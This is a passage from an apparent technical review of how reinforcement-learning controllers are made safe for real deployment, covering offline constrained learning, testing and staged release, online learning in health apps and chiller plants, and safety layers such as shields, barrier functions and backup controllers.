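$V_r^{\pi}$ and $V_c^{\pi}$ are the expected return and cost, and $\xi$ is the limit. Training raises the weight $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise. Developers can avoid estimating costs by imitating only the recorded episodes that stayed within the limit, or by training a sequence model to produce actions that match a desired reward and cost given as inputs.

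When a penalty enforces a cost limit, the danger with unseen actions is underestimating their cost, rather than overestimating their return. If the cost estimate is too low, the action looks safe, the penalty weight $\lambda$ stays low, and the policy breaks the limit. If the estimate is too high, the policy gives up reward unnecessarily. Even a small error in the estimated cost can put a policy over the limit, whereas a small error in the estimated return rarely matters much.

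Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. Their DSRL collection has over 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks, including driving in traffic and steering robots around hazards. They trained seven methods under three cost limits and reported detailed results for 23 of the tasks. In the table, a cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

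| Method | Robots, Safety Gymnasium | Robots, Bullet Safety Gym | Driving, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all records | 2.30 | 3.35 | 2.09 |
| Imitate safe records only | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| Sequence model (CDT) | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.59 |
| Q-learning with penalty (BCQ-Lag) | 2.88 | 3.70 | 1.01 |
| Q-learning with penalty (BEAR-Lag) | 2.06 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Q-learning with cost-based restrictions (CPQ) | 3.15 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
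| Corrected data distribution (COptiDICE) | 1.54 | 2.86 | 2.22 |

None of the seven methods kept its average cost below the limit in all three simulators. Simple imitation of safe records came close but earned low rewards. CPQ was the most erratic. Its cost was over 12 times the limit on one task with a simulated car, but in the driving simulator it had almost no cost and almost no reward, which would be consistent with a car that barely moves.

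Most methods violated safety limits less when they had more data. Several got much worse when Liu and colleagues relabelled some dangerous episodes as safe and rewarding. A cooling plant with a faulty temperature sensor could produce mislabelled records like these by accident.

DSRL is now three years old and entirely simulated. A 2025 comparison on real equipment also gave mixed results. Zhan and colleagues built a testbed with 22 servers and one air-cooling unit, set a limit of 22°C for the cold air, and ran several controllers for six hours each at low, medium and high load. CQL used little energy but did badly on the temperature limit, which the researchers called unacceptable. Their own offline method never breached the limit, even though it has no formal constraint, only a penalty in the reward that grows as the air gets too warm. Versions with a penalty five or ten times as large used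 about the same energy and had no breaches either. But each method ran for only 18 hours, so the test is better evidence that CQL failed than that the new method is safe.

### From a finished policy to a release

The learning methods don't guarantee a safe policy, so supporters of fixing the policy before release rely heavily on what happens between training and full use.

Before any training, the developer can use the counts that SPIBB relies on to find where the recorded data are thin. Liu and colleagues recommend plotting each recorded episode by its total reward and total cost. If every high-reward episode is also a high-cost one, the records contain no example of the high-reward, low-cost behaviour the developer wants, and a learner trained to maximize reward will favour dangerous behaviour. The developer can also use the records to estimate how well the new policy would do, although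 such estimates have their own problems.

The next step is to look for failures. Most simulator runs of a good policy reveal none, so researchers search for episodes that are likely to fail. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues generate test episodes with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a population of episodes, scores each on how likely it is to lead to a failure, recombines the promising ones and repeats until the simulation budget runs out. Machine-learning models help with the scoring, so the tester doesn't have to simulate every candidate in full.

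*Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of fault that such tests can look for. A functional fault takes the system into an unsafe state, such as running a red light. A reward fault is a disappointing result, such as arriving late. Avoiding one kind often makes the other more likely. A car that ignores a stop sign arrives sooner, so a tester who looks only at the reward would rate that run highly.

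*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, 2022) describes a way to test how a policy handles danger. A search first explores the task until it hits dead ends, and the points where it has to backtrack mark the boundary of safe territory. The tester then places the policy near those points and checks whether it avoids the danger. The paper demonstrates the method on the video game Super Mario Bros., where dead ends are easy to recognise.

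A search that finds no failures is hard to turn into an estimate of the failure rate. The bound of $3/n$ from the previous section requires trials drawn from normal use, and a search deliberately picks abnormal ones. A search can show that a policy is bad with less testing than random trials need, but a developer who has to demonstrate a failure rate still needs the random trials.

*Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies of RL testing published between 2013 and May 2025. The studies cover what a test is for, how to generate it, how to decide whether the system passed, and how to tell when there has been enough testing. Most deal with robustness and safety in systems with a single learner. The review lists eleven gaps, including a lack of validation in real applications and too few tests of fairness and of how well a policy generalises.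 Many methods have only been tried on simple tasks, and the same test can catch a fault on one run and miss it on the next because the policy or its surroundings behave randomly. The field is also young, with 57% of the studies published in 2023 and 2024. Developers can take useful ideas from this research, but it does not yet offer a finished procedure that a regulator could require.

Shadow mode follows simulated tests. The policy receives live readings and proposes actions while the existing controller stays in charge, and engineers compare the proposals with what the controller did. This catches practical errors, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong units or a proposal to close every valve. But it can't show what the policy's actions would have led to. If the policy proposes slower fans and the old controller keeps them fast, the room stays cool, so engineers can't test how the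 policy would respond to the warmer room that slower fans would have caused.

A limited release tests the policy on a small part of the system while the old controller runs the rest. The operator extends the policy's share if results are good and otherwise rolls back, returning control to the old controller or an earlier policy. Rollback is simple with a fixed policy because a saved copy behaves the same way when restored. But rollback works only if the harm is slow enough to notice and can be undone. In a server room, an operator can switch back within minutes. In Laroche and colleagues' example of a treatment whose effects take years to appear, rollback would do little for the patients already treated.

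### Fixed policies in the field

An early example came from Loon, a sister company of Google that used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access until it closed in 2021. These balloons could only rise or sink, so their controllers steered by finding a height where the wind blew the right way. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in a simulator, using past wind data with random variations, and then flew it on real balloons. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, the policy kept balloons near their target better than Loon's previous algorithm did. Errors had limited consequences, because a balloon that drifts off station interrupts a service and can usually find its way back.

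Zhan and colleagues doubted that a simulator would work for a server room, where heat moves in complicated ways as the load shifts between servers. They argued that simulators are expensive and still differ greatly from reality. Meta's simulator-trained cooling policy suggests that such a policy can sometimes work despite these differences, but the data centre Zhan and colleagues studied is a good test of learning from records alone.

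The data center hosts a large Chinese video-sharing website, and its operator let the team use two rooms. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, or about 180,000 and 140,000 samples at five-minute intervals. Researchers often train on a million samples for much simpler benchmark tasks. The samples also varied little, because conventional controllers had produced nearly all of them.

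To make up for this, the team built some physics into the learner. A graph network represents which sensors sit near which cooling units, and training favours predictions that respect time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of motion hold equally well when time runs backwards. The policy sets each unit's fan speed and cold-water valve opening, so a room with 11 units has 22 settings. Training rewards the policy for high predicted value and penalises it for straying from recorded actions. In use, each command is the average of the policy's last five outputs, which prevents sudden jumps.

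The team chose among candidate policies using estimates from the records and "open-loop" inspections, in which they checked what a policy would do without letting it act. The operator then released the policy in stages, letting it control four units in each room, later six, and finally all of them.

| Units under the policy's control | Room A: reduction in cooling energy per unit of server energy | Room B: reduction |
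|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All (11 in A, 10 in B) | 21% | 20% |

Zhan and colleagues recorded no breach of a safety or operating limit over a total of about 2,000 hours. This is the best field evidence for offline learning so far, and more than a simulated benchmark could provide, but several details make it less decisive than it sounds.

The results for all units come from runs of 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other. The savings also cover only the air-cooling units. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers. The team checked the water pumps and the incoming water temperature before and after the policy took over and found no clear change, but the check covered only about two days in each room.

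In the longest comparison, the policy and the old controllers ran for two weeks each, one after the other, and both kept the cold air below the 25°C limit. The policy saved energy while maintaining the room's existing safety, as the operator wanted, but the trial can't show that it was safer than the old controllers. Even if each of the 2,000 hours counted as an independent trial, the $3/n$ rule would still allow a breach rate as high as one every 28 days or so.

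Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new records every few months and retraining the policy, since server loads and other conditions change. Each new policy would need its own inspections and gradual release. That's manageable at a few updates a year, but if conditions change faster than the operator can repeat those steps, the policy in service will have passed tests for conditions that no longer hold.

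## The case for letting the system keep learning in use

The most developed case for learning in use comes from digital health, especially the group around the Harvard statistician Susan Murphy. People's habits can change faster than conditions in a server room, and new users may differ from earlier ones. Engineers who control buildings with ageing equipment make a similar case.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Murphy co-wrote, accepts that a fixed policy is sometimes enough. An RL driver trained entirely in simulation beat champion human players of the racing game Gran Turismo with its policy fixed. It had a realistic simulator to practise in, and the core of the task stayed the same from race to race. An app that encourages people to exercise has neither advantage. The survey argues that policies fixed from earlier users' data often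 suit new users poorly, and that recommender systems and online marketplaces have the same problem.

### When the right records don't exist

Murphy's group had little data to learn from before the dental-care trial. The earlier study available to it had tracked the brushing of 32 people for 28 days, according to the group's guide, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. Even a much longer record of brushing can't by itself show how a prompt would change how people brush.

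The chiller plants had more data but a similar gap. The hand-written rules had produced about ten times as many records as the learning controller, but those records varied too little to show, for example, how the number of water pumps affected energy use. Luo and colleagues therefore ended up training only on the controller's own data.

A policy that was right at release can also become wrong. In one plant, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced water at 43°F. The controller learned to set it to 47°F, which produced water at the 45°F limit. A policy fixed before the sensor drifted would presumably have kept overcooling the water. But if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the learned 47°F setting could put the water over the limit until the controller adapted.

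When a system interacts with people, a poor policy can end the chance to correct it, because someone who gets too many badly timed prompts may stop reading them or delete the app. The dental-care app learned *whether* to send a prompt but not *when*, since it always used the usual brushing times that each participant gave at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which uses data from the trial, describes how people's actual brushing times can drift away from such fixed times.

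### Limits on what the learner may cost

Designers also have to limit the harm a system does while it is learning. The usual mathematical starting point is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an RL problem by its states, its actions, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cap already described, a limit $\xi$ on the expected total cost. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to its convenience. The cost has the same structure as the return, so a learner can combine the two into a single number.

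The Lagrangian method does this with the adjustable penalty weight $\lambda$ described in the previous section. A system that learns in use can update the weight from the costs it observes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{V}_c - \xi)\big)$$

$\hat{V}_c$ is the latest estimate of the expected total cost, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the penalty responds. Suppose a plant can run hard, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 per day, or gently, for a reward of 6 and no cost. The limit is 1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. After the penalty, running hard scores $10 - 2\lambda$ and running gently scores $6 + \lambda$, so running gently scores higher only once $\lambda$ exceeds 4/3.

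1. Each hard day adds 0.2 to $\lambda$. The plant therefore runs at three times its limit for seven days before the learner switches.
2. Each gentle day then takes 0.1 off $\lambda$, and the learner soon switches back.
3. It settles into a cycle of one hard day and two gentle ones. The average cost is exactly 1, as required, but one day in three is still at three times the limit.

The method needs breaches to learn, and it treats a breach as acceptable if lower-cost episodes offset it. Rare harms make both problems worse. A system that incurs zero cost in 99 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other meets an average limit of 1. If the learner estimates cost from batches of 20 episodes, about 82% of the batches will contain no costly episode ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$), and the penalty will shrink after each of them.

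Other kinds of limit treat this system differently. Assume that the whole cost of 100 falls in a single step:

| Kind of limit | Requirement | Result for this system | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Average cost per episode at most 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Probability | At most 5% of episodes cost more than 1 | 1% | Yes |
| CVaR | Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 1 | 20 | No |
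| Every step, with certainty | No step ever costs more than 1 | 100 | No |

A limit on probability ignores the size of the breach, so the system would still pass if its bad episode had a cost of 10,000. CVaR takes size into account. The worst 5 episodes in 100 are the bad one and four harmless ones, so the average cost of the five is 20. But CVaR can also understate very rare disasters. If the cost of 100 came once in 10,000 episodes, the worst 5% would average 0.2, and the system would pass.

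Probability limits are also hard to enforce directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which caps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. The chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that number, so the substitute is safe, but it can be much stricter than the designer intended. If each breach lasts ten unsafe steps, a cap of 0.01 allows a breach in only one episode in 1,000, when the designer meant to allow one in 100.

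The limit on every step guards most strictly against sudden harm, but it allows slow harm to accumulate, since a hundred steps at a cost of 1 each would satisfy it. The limit also has to hold with certainty. If a designer limits only the *expected* cost of each step, the bad step above still passes, because a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred averages 1.

Limits on the expected total, on probability and on CVaR all apply to the distribution of a policy's outcomes. A learner has to estimate that distribution, usually from its own mistakes, so these limits ordinarily protect people only after learning has finished, and only if the estimates are right. A designer could apply them to every interim policy, with a margin for error, but would need good data on each policy before using it. Limits on every step can protect people during learning, provided the system can tell before it acts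 whether an action would break one.

The chiller controller shows how much depends on that condition. It had 59 limits on its actions, such as the permitted range for a water temperature setting, and it could check those exactly before sending a command. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which it had to predict, and the plant sometimes went over those. (A separate safety layer can do this sort of checking for any policy, and how well constrained learners keep to their limits in tests is a question of its own.)

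### Running a learner day to day

In the dental-care trial, the main harm to avoid was annoying participants, and the designers relied more on operating rules than on formal constraints. The trial recruited patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024 and gave each one a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an hour before the participant's usual brushing time, the Oralytics algorithm decided whether to send a prompt. Each person took part for 70 days, so the algorithm had 140 decisions per person to learn from.

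With so little data, Murphy's group used a simple linear model based on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The algorithm treats each decision almost separately instead of planning ahead, so its designers subtracted a hand-set penalty from the reward to discourage too many prompts. All participants shared one model. Trella and colleagues later re-ran the trial in simulation to see whether sharing had helped. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with a shared model and 69.4 with separate ones, a difference that is probably real but small.

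The algorithm never becomes certain of its choice. It sends a prompt with a probability that rises smoothly with the estimated benefit, $x$, but stays between two bounds:

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{\left[1 + c\,e^{-bx}\right]^k}$$

The bounds are $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve. The actual probability is an average of $\rho$ over the values of $x$ that are plausible given the data. The bounds keep the app trying both options, so researchers can later compare them in every situation, but they also lead to worse decisions for participants. If the bounds were 0.2 and 0.8, the app would go against its own best estimate in at least 28 of a person's 140 decisions, on average. That's tolerable for toothbrushing reminders, but if an action could have side effects, as a drug could, the designers have to rule out unsafe options before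 the algorithm chooses.

The smooth curve improves reliability. Gazi and colleagues describe research on learners whose simple models don't match reality, which is usually the case. Some of these learners never converge, and the same algorithm can reach different policies when researchers rerun it in the same environment.

The weekly updates followed a schedule fixed in advance, and the team did not adjust the method by hand. US rules on publicly funded trials require researchers to register the intervention beforehand, including any algorithm in it, and unplanned changes would have made the results hard to replicate. So the policy could adapt during the trial, but the team couldn't freely redesign the learning algorithm if it performed poorly.

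The team also specified three fallbacks in advance. Each morning the algorithm drew up prompts for the next 70 days instead of one, so a phone that missed an update could follow the last schedule it had received. If the service couldn't build a schedule, it chose each prompt by the equivalent of a coin flip. If data arrived damaged or late, the algorithm stored them but left them out of its update.

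Automatic checks ran throughout the trial. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* sorts problems into three grades:

- **Red** problems threaten participants or the scientific value of the data, for example when someone gets far too many prompts or the database stops saving. The engineers get an email at once and have to act immediately.
- **Yellow** problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, such as missing sensor data. They also trigger an email but are less urgent, because the fallbacks keep the app running.
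- **Green** problems need only a written record, so that later analysis can allow for them.

These checks can detect signs of a problem, such as a prompt count outside its normal range, but they can't establish that this week's policy is good. According to the same paper, researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial has ended. This is a large concession to people who want to test each version before release.

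Validation afterwards depends on the logs. The team saved every state, action and reward, the probability of choosing each action, the random seeds and each version of the code. The probabilities are particularly important because researchers may be unable to reconstruct them if the code has changed. Standard statistical methods also assume that participants are independent, but a shared model breaks this assumption because one person's brushing in March can affect another's prompts in April. Gazi and colleagues report that valid analysis is possible for some smooth algorithms of this kind, but with wider margins of error.

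### What went wrong, and what the app learned

Trella and colleagues list seven incidents that affected the algorithm during the trial:

| Fault | Incidents | Days affected | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's service went down | 2 | 4 | 23 and 24 | Last schedule on the phone |
| The service couldn't read its own database | 3 | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | Coin flip |
| Data on app use didn't arrive | 2 | 8 | 1 each time | Data left out of the update |

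All seven were ordinary software faults, and none involved the policy learning something harmful. Apart from the missed updates, the same faults could also have occurred with a fixed policy on the same servers. The fallbacks handled them all without changes to the algorithm.

The alarms did less well on two other problems. In the first, a different part of the system didn't wait long enough for the algorithm's reply and sent some participants an empty schedule, which presumably left them without prompts. Clinical staff noticed on a dashboard that few phones had any prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault the next business day. The team graded this green because the algorithm was working properly, though the problem may have been more serious for participants. In the second, an engineering error caused the system to save data from 7 of the 79 participants incorrectly, making it unusable.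 Preserving data was one of the monitoring scheme's two purposes, so losing data from 9% of participants is a significant failure.

Trella and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference in that situation. If the real algorithm's estimates moved well away from the simulated ones, the learning was probably genuine. The algorithm learned that prompts help in the evening for people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds and had received few prompts, and that they don't help in the morning for people who already brushed for about 100 seconds and had received more prompts. In another situation, the estimates rose steadily as if the algorithm were learning, but the simulations produced similar patterns by chance.

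This is good evidence that the app learned something about when prompts work, but not that participants brushed better than they would have under a fixed policy, because every participant had the learning version. The analysis also did not cover the main health results.

### Learning on live chillers

Mistakes are more serious in a chiller plant, and Luo and colleagues gave their controller a stronger fallback. The hand-written rules stayed in place and took over automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. The engineers or Trane could also switch the controller off at any time, and a person then had to switch it back on. A plant that has run on rules for years has a well-tested policy to return to, and falling back on a coin flip there would make no sense.

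The controller explored only 5% of the time. To catch bad models before they reached the plant, the engineers wrote a few dozen tests based on what cooling experts knew, such as how energy use should change when an extra chiller runs on a mild day. They changed one setting at a time, compared the model's predictions with the expected change and used the average error as the main criterion for deploying a new model. Developers can run tests like these before deployment, which partly answers the objection that nobody can check a learning system until afterwards.

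The limits needed more work than the engineers had expected. Facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write down every rule. Some limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that were routine under the hand-written rules. The engineers found these problems by running the controller on the real plant and worked with Trane to loosen the limits. Even a learner that respects every limit may therefore have been given the wrong limits.

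To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues let the controller and the rules run the plant on alternate days, discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. This is a fairer comparison than running one for weeks and then the other. In one trial, the savings grew over the months, as they should if continued learning helps, but the engineers had also fixed software faults during that time, and the weather had turned cooler.

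The trials compared a learning controller with hand-written rules. Neither they nor the dental-care trial compared a learner with a frozen copy of itself, which would show whether learning *in use* was worth its risks. Luo and colleagues explain that testing variants side by side would have taken too long because each needs to run through a wide range of conditions. That's a fair reason, but the central claim of this view is still supported more by argument than by measurement.

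### Alternating between learning and redesign

Gazi and colleagues describe a cycle in which the algorithm learns during a deployment, people analyse its records offline, and the next deployment uses a revised algorithm. They don't propose that a system simply keep learning forever. Learning and analysis can overlap, since researchers can study last month's data while the system keeps running.

Their main example is HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks. The first version didn't learn. At each decision point it sent a suggestion with 60% probability, which produced the kind of records the dental-care team had lacked. For the second version, the team used those records to choose the model's inputs, set its starting estimates and build simulators for comparing designs. They also used the records to estimate how a suggestion affects later activity, which they could never have estimated reliably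 from one person's data, and added that estimate to the reward. The new algorithm adapted to each user separately.

The first version served sedentary adults in the Midwest, the second and third served people with mild high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth served people with obesity in the Southwest. The old data were useful each time, but the team couldn't assume those data described the new users. Gazi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have little systematic understanding of how well knowledge carries over when the population or the technology changes.

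The cycle also creates a conflict between the interests of current and future users. An algorithm that quickly settles on the best-looking option serves its current users well but collects little data on the alternatives. HeartSteps bounded its probabilities, as the dental-care app did, which probably reduced the benefit to its current users in order to help the next group.

Between deployments of HeartSteps, the team made several changes offline: they removed suggestions that hadn't worked, added sensors and changed what the reward measured. An algorithm can't make such changes by updating its estimates, because they alter what it observes, what it can do and what counts as success.

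## The case for a separate safety layer around any policy

Researchers in formal methods, control theory and run-time assurance (the engineering of checks that act while a system operates) prefer not to let safety depend on how well training went, so they put a safety layer between the policy and the equipment to check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones. The check needs only the action and the current situation, so it works the same way whether the policy is fixed or still changing. The layer can also be much simpler than the policy, which gives engineers a better chance of proving its properties. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe one such method as a source of provable safety in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

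### Why not verify the policy itself?

A developer could instead try to prove that the policy never chooses an unsafe action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks on single decisions from checks on whole sequences. A check on a single decision needs a set of inputs and a forbidden output. For a robot facing an obstacle, the inputs could be every laser reading that sensor noise might produce there, and the forbidden output would be "forward". Some verifiers search for a reading that makes the network choose "forward". Others calculate bounds on the network's outputs for the whole set at once, and split the set into smaller pieces if the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

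Checking whether a neural network can produce an unsafe output is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the network's size. Finding every input that leads to an unsafe output is harder still. In one survey's comparison, an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a small aircraft collision-avoidance task. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds but found only 90.5% of the unsafe region.

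Even an exact answer covers only one decision, so a policy can pass at every step and still steer the system into a situation with no safe way out. To check sequences of decisions, the verifier also needs a model of the surroundings, and its estimate of where the system might end up becomes less precise further into the future. Updating the policy also invalidates the proof. Waiting two hours for a new proof could work for a system that learns once a week, but not for one that learns after every trip.

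Approximate verification can still improve a policy during training. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, do this in four steps:

1. Engineers describe a region of situations and an action that would be unsafe there.
2. When the system enters that region, the method samples other situations from it and runs them through the policy network.
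3. The share of samples in which the network would choose the unsafe action becomes a penalty.
4. After an unsafe event that no existing rule covers, the method adds a new rule for the action taken and a small region around that situation.

An ordinary cost signal records a collision at only one spot, so the learner has to crash at many nearby spots before it avoids the area. The sampled penalty covers the whole area without further crashes. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee on the sampling's accuracy and reports fewer unsafe states on benchmarks and in real robot navigation.

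That guarantee applies only to the measurement, and a penalty discourages unsafe actions without preventing them. Even if 1,000 random samples contained no unsafe choice, the policy could still choose unsafely in up to 0.3% of the region, by the $3/n$ rule. The penalty would reduce visits to dangerous states, but a separate mechanism would have to stop the policy when it chose an unsafe action.

### Three designs for the layer

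A vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed $v$ = 10 m/s and can brake at $b$ = 5 m/s² has a stopping distance of $v^2/2b$, or 10 m. A safety layer therefore has to intervene before the gap shrinks to 10 m.

The first design, a shield, works out which actions to permit from a model of the system and a formal safety rule, such as "the car never touches the obstacle". Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version that allows for chance. For each available action, the shield calculates the probability of breaking the rule within the next $k$ steps, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. It permits action $a$ if

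$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a')$$

where $\delta$ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a 1% risk, $\delta = 0.5$ permits actions with a risk of up to 2%, and $\delta = 1$ permits only the safest. The policy chooses freely among the permitted actions. At least one action always remains available, but in a bad enough situation that action may be dangerous too.

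The shield therefore has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the car is 15 m from the obstacle and chooses once a second between holding its speed and braking. Holding speed for one second leaves a gap of 5 m, so a shield that looks one second ahead permits it, even though a crash is then unavoidable. A shield that looks three seconds ahead covers the whole stop. It calculates that holding speed for one second and then braking would take 20 m, so it makes the car brake immediately.

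A control barrier function suits continuous actions such as acceleration. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive wherever the system can still stay safe, and negative elsewhere. For the car, it can be the distance to spare, $h = d - v^2/2b$, where $d$ is the gap to the obstacle. The layer permits an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With plenty of distance to spare, $h$ may fall quickly. At $h = 0$ it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. If the policy proposes an action $u_\pi$ that breaks the condition, the layer finds the smallest correction that satisfies it:

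$$\min_u \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition caps the car's acceleration at $h/2 - 5$:

| Gap to obstacle | Distance to spare | Highest acceleration permitted | Correction if the policy holds its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | None |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | None |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | Half braking |
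| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | Full braking |

The cap never calls for harder braking than the car can deliver, as long as $h$ starts at zero or above.

The third design switches to a simpler backup controller. The policy stays in full control until its next action would take the system out of the region where engineers have proved the backup safe, and then the backup takes over. For the car, the backup is full braking. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels 1 m between checks, so the switch has to act once the gap is below 11 m. The chiller controllers described earlier used a looser version, which could fall back to hand-written rules after the plant had exceeded a limit.

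Backup switching appeals to aircraft engineers because existing certification standards can cover the backup even where they can't cover the policy. Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, describes monitors that could trigger the switch, including one for the state of the whole system and one for the neural network's confidence in its output. Switching is more abrupt than a shield or a barrier function because it discards the policy's action altogether. A shield leaves the policy a choice of safe actions, and a barrier function changes the action only as much as necessary.

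### What the guarantee depends on

If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 m to stop, but all three layers still calculate with 5 m/s². The switch triggers only when the gap is down to 11 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s despite full braking. The proof is valid, but it assumes the car can brake as hard as it does on a dry road.

Engineers could design the layer to assume the road is always wet. The car would then stop in time on wet or dry roads, but on dry roads it would start braking with twice the gap it needs. They could also have the car estimate the road's grip as it drives, but the guarantee would then depend on that estimate too.

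Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the speedometer shows 9 m/s when the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the layer calculates a stopping distance of 8.1 m and intervenes nearly 2 m too late. A margin can compensate for errors of a known size, but not for unexpected sensor failures.

The layer also needs a backup action that is always available and safe. Braking works for a car when the road behind it is empty, but much less well when a lorry is close behind. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be a controller that can keep it flying.

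Engineers may be unable to write a barrier function by hand for a complicated system. They can train a neural network to act as one, but Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey that this shifts the burden of verification rather than removing it, because engineers must then verify the network itself.

### Results from games, cockpit software and a fighter jet

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested their shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. While the snake travelled along a corridor, the shield calculated the risks of each turn at the next crossing, looking 15 steps ahead. A simple learner with the shield never lost a training game by colliding. It won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for a learner without the shield.

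Calculations that looked up to 17 steps ahead always finished within a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps and averaged more than ten seconds near 30. That delay is acceptable for a factory robot that makes a decision every few minutes, but too long for a car. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) also describe the computation needed to check actions at run time as significant. Snake is also a favourable test because the shield had the exact rules of the game and a model of how the opponent behaved.

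The more recent *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies a safety layer to software that warns pilots of a possible collision. The new ACAS X system takes its advice from a very large precomputed table that scores every possible advisory in every situation. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce two simplified open-source versions of the table, then checked the networks on every entry and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. The software looks for a stored correction first and runs the network only if there is none.

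| | Turning advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every entry, which no amount of random testing could establish. But the guarantee holds only at the table's grid points. The bearings in the turning table are on average 9° apart, and when an aircraft is between two of them, the software uses the nearest point. The turning table also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a version covering the full range of speeds would have about 1.2 billion entries in each of its parts.

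The safety net provides weaker evidence about learned policies in general. The networks compress a policy table that engineers had already calculated, so a correct answer existed for every entry. People usually use RL for tasks that have no such table. The corrections also fit only one network, so engineers would have to repeat the full check if its weights changed. This kind of safety net therefore can't protect a policy that keeps learning while in use.

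Learned controllers have been tested in flight on the X-62A VISTA, an experimental jet based on the F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they first beat human pilots five times out of five in simulation, without having learned the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. They flew the real jet in December 2022 and April 2023, then flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks in September 2023. The US defence research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulations.

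Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently, but according to Edwards Air Force Base, they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA said the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). Such quick changes are a good argument for a backup that doesn't depend on the current version of the software.

The flights are poor evidence for the automatic layers described above, though, because the backup was a trained test pilot with a switch rather than a small, verified program. The pilots never used the switch in the dogfights, so those flights couldn't show how well the backup would have worked. The Air Force also describes the controllers as machine learning, which is a broader term than RL.

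### Objections to safety layers

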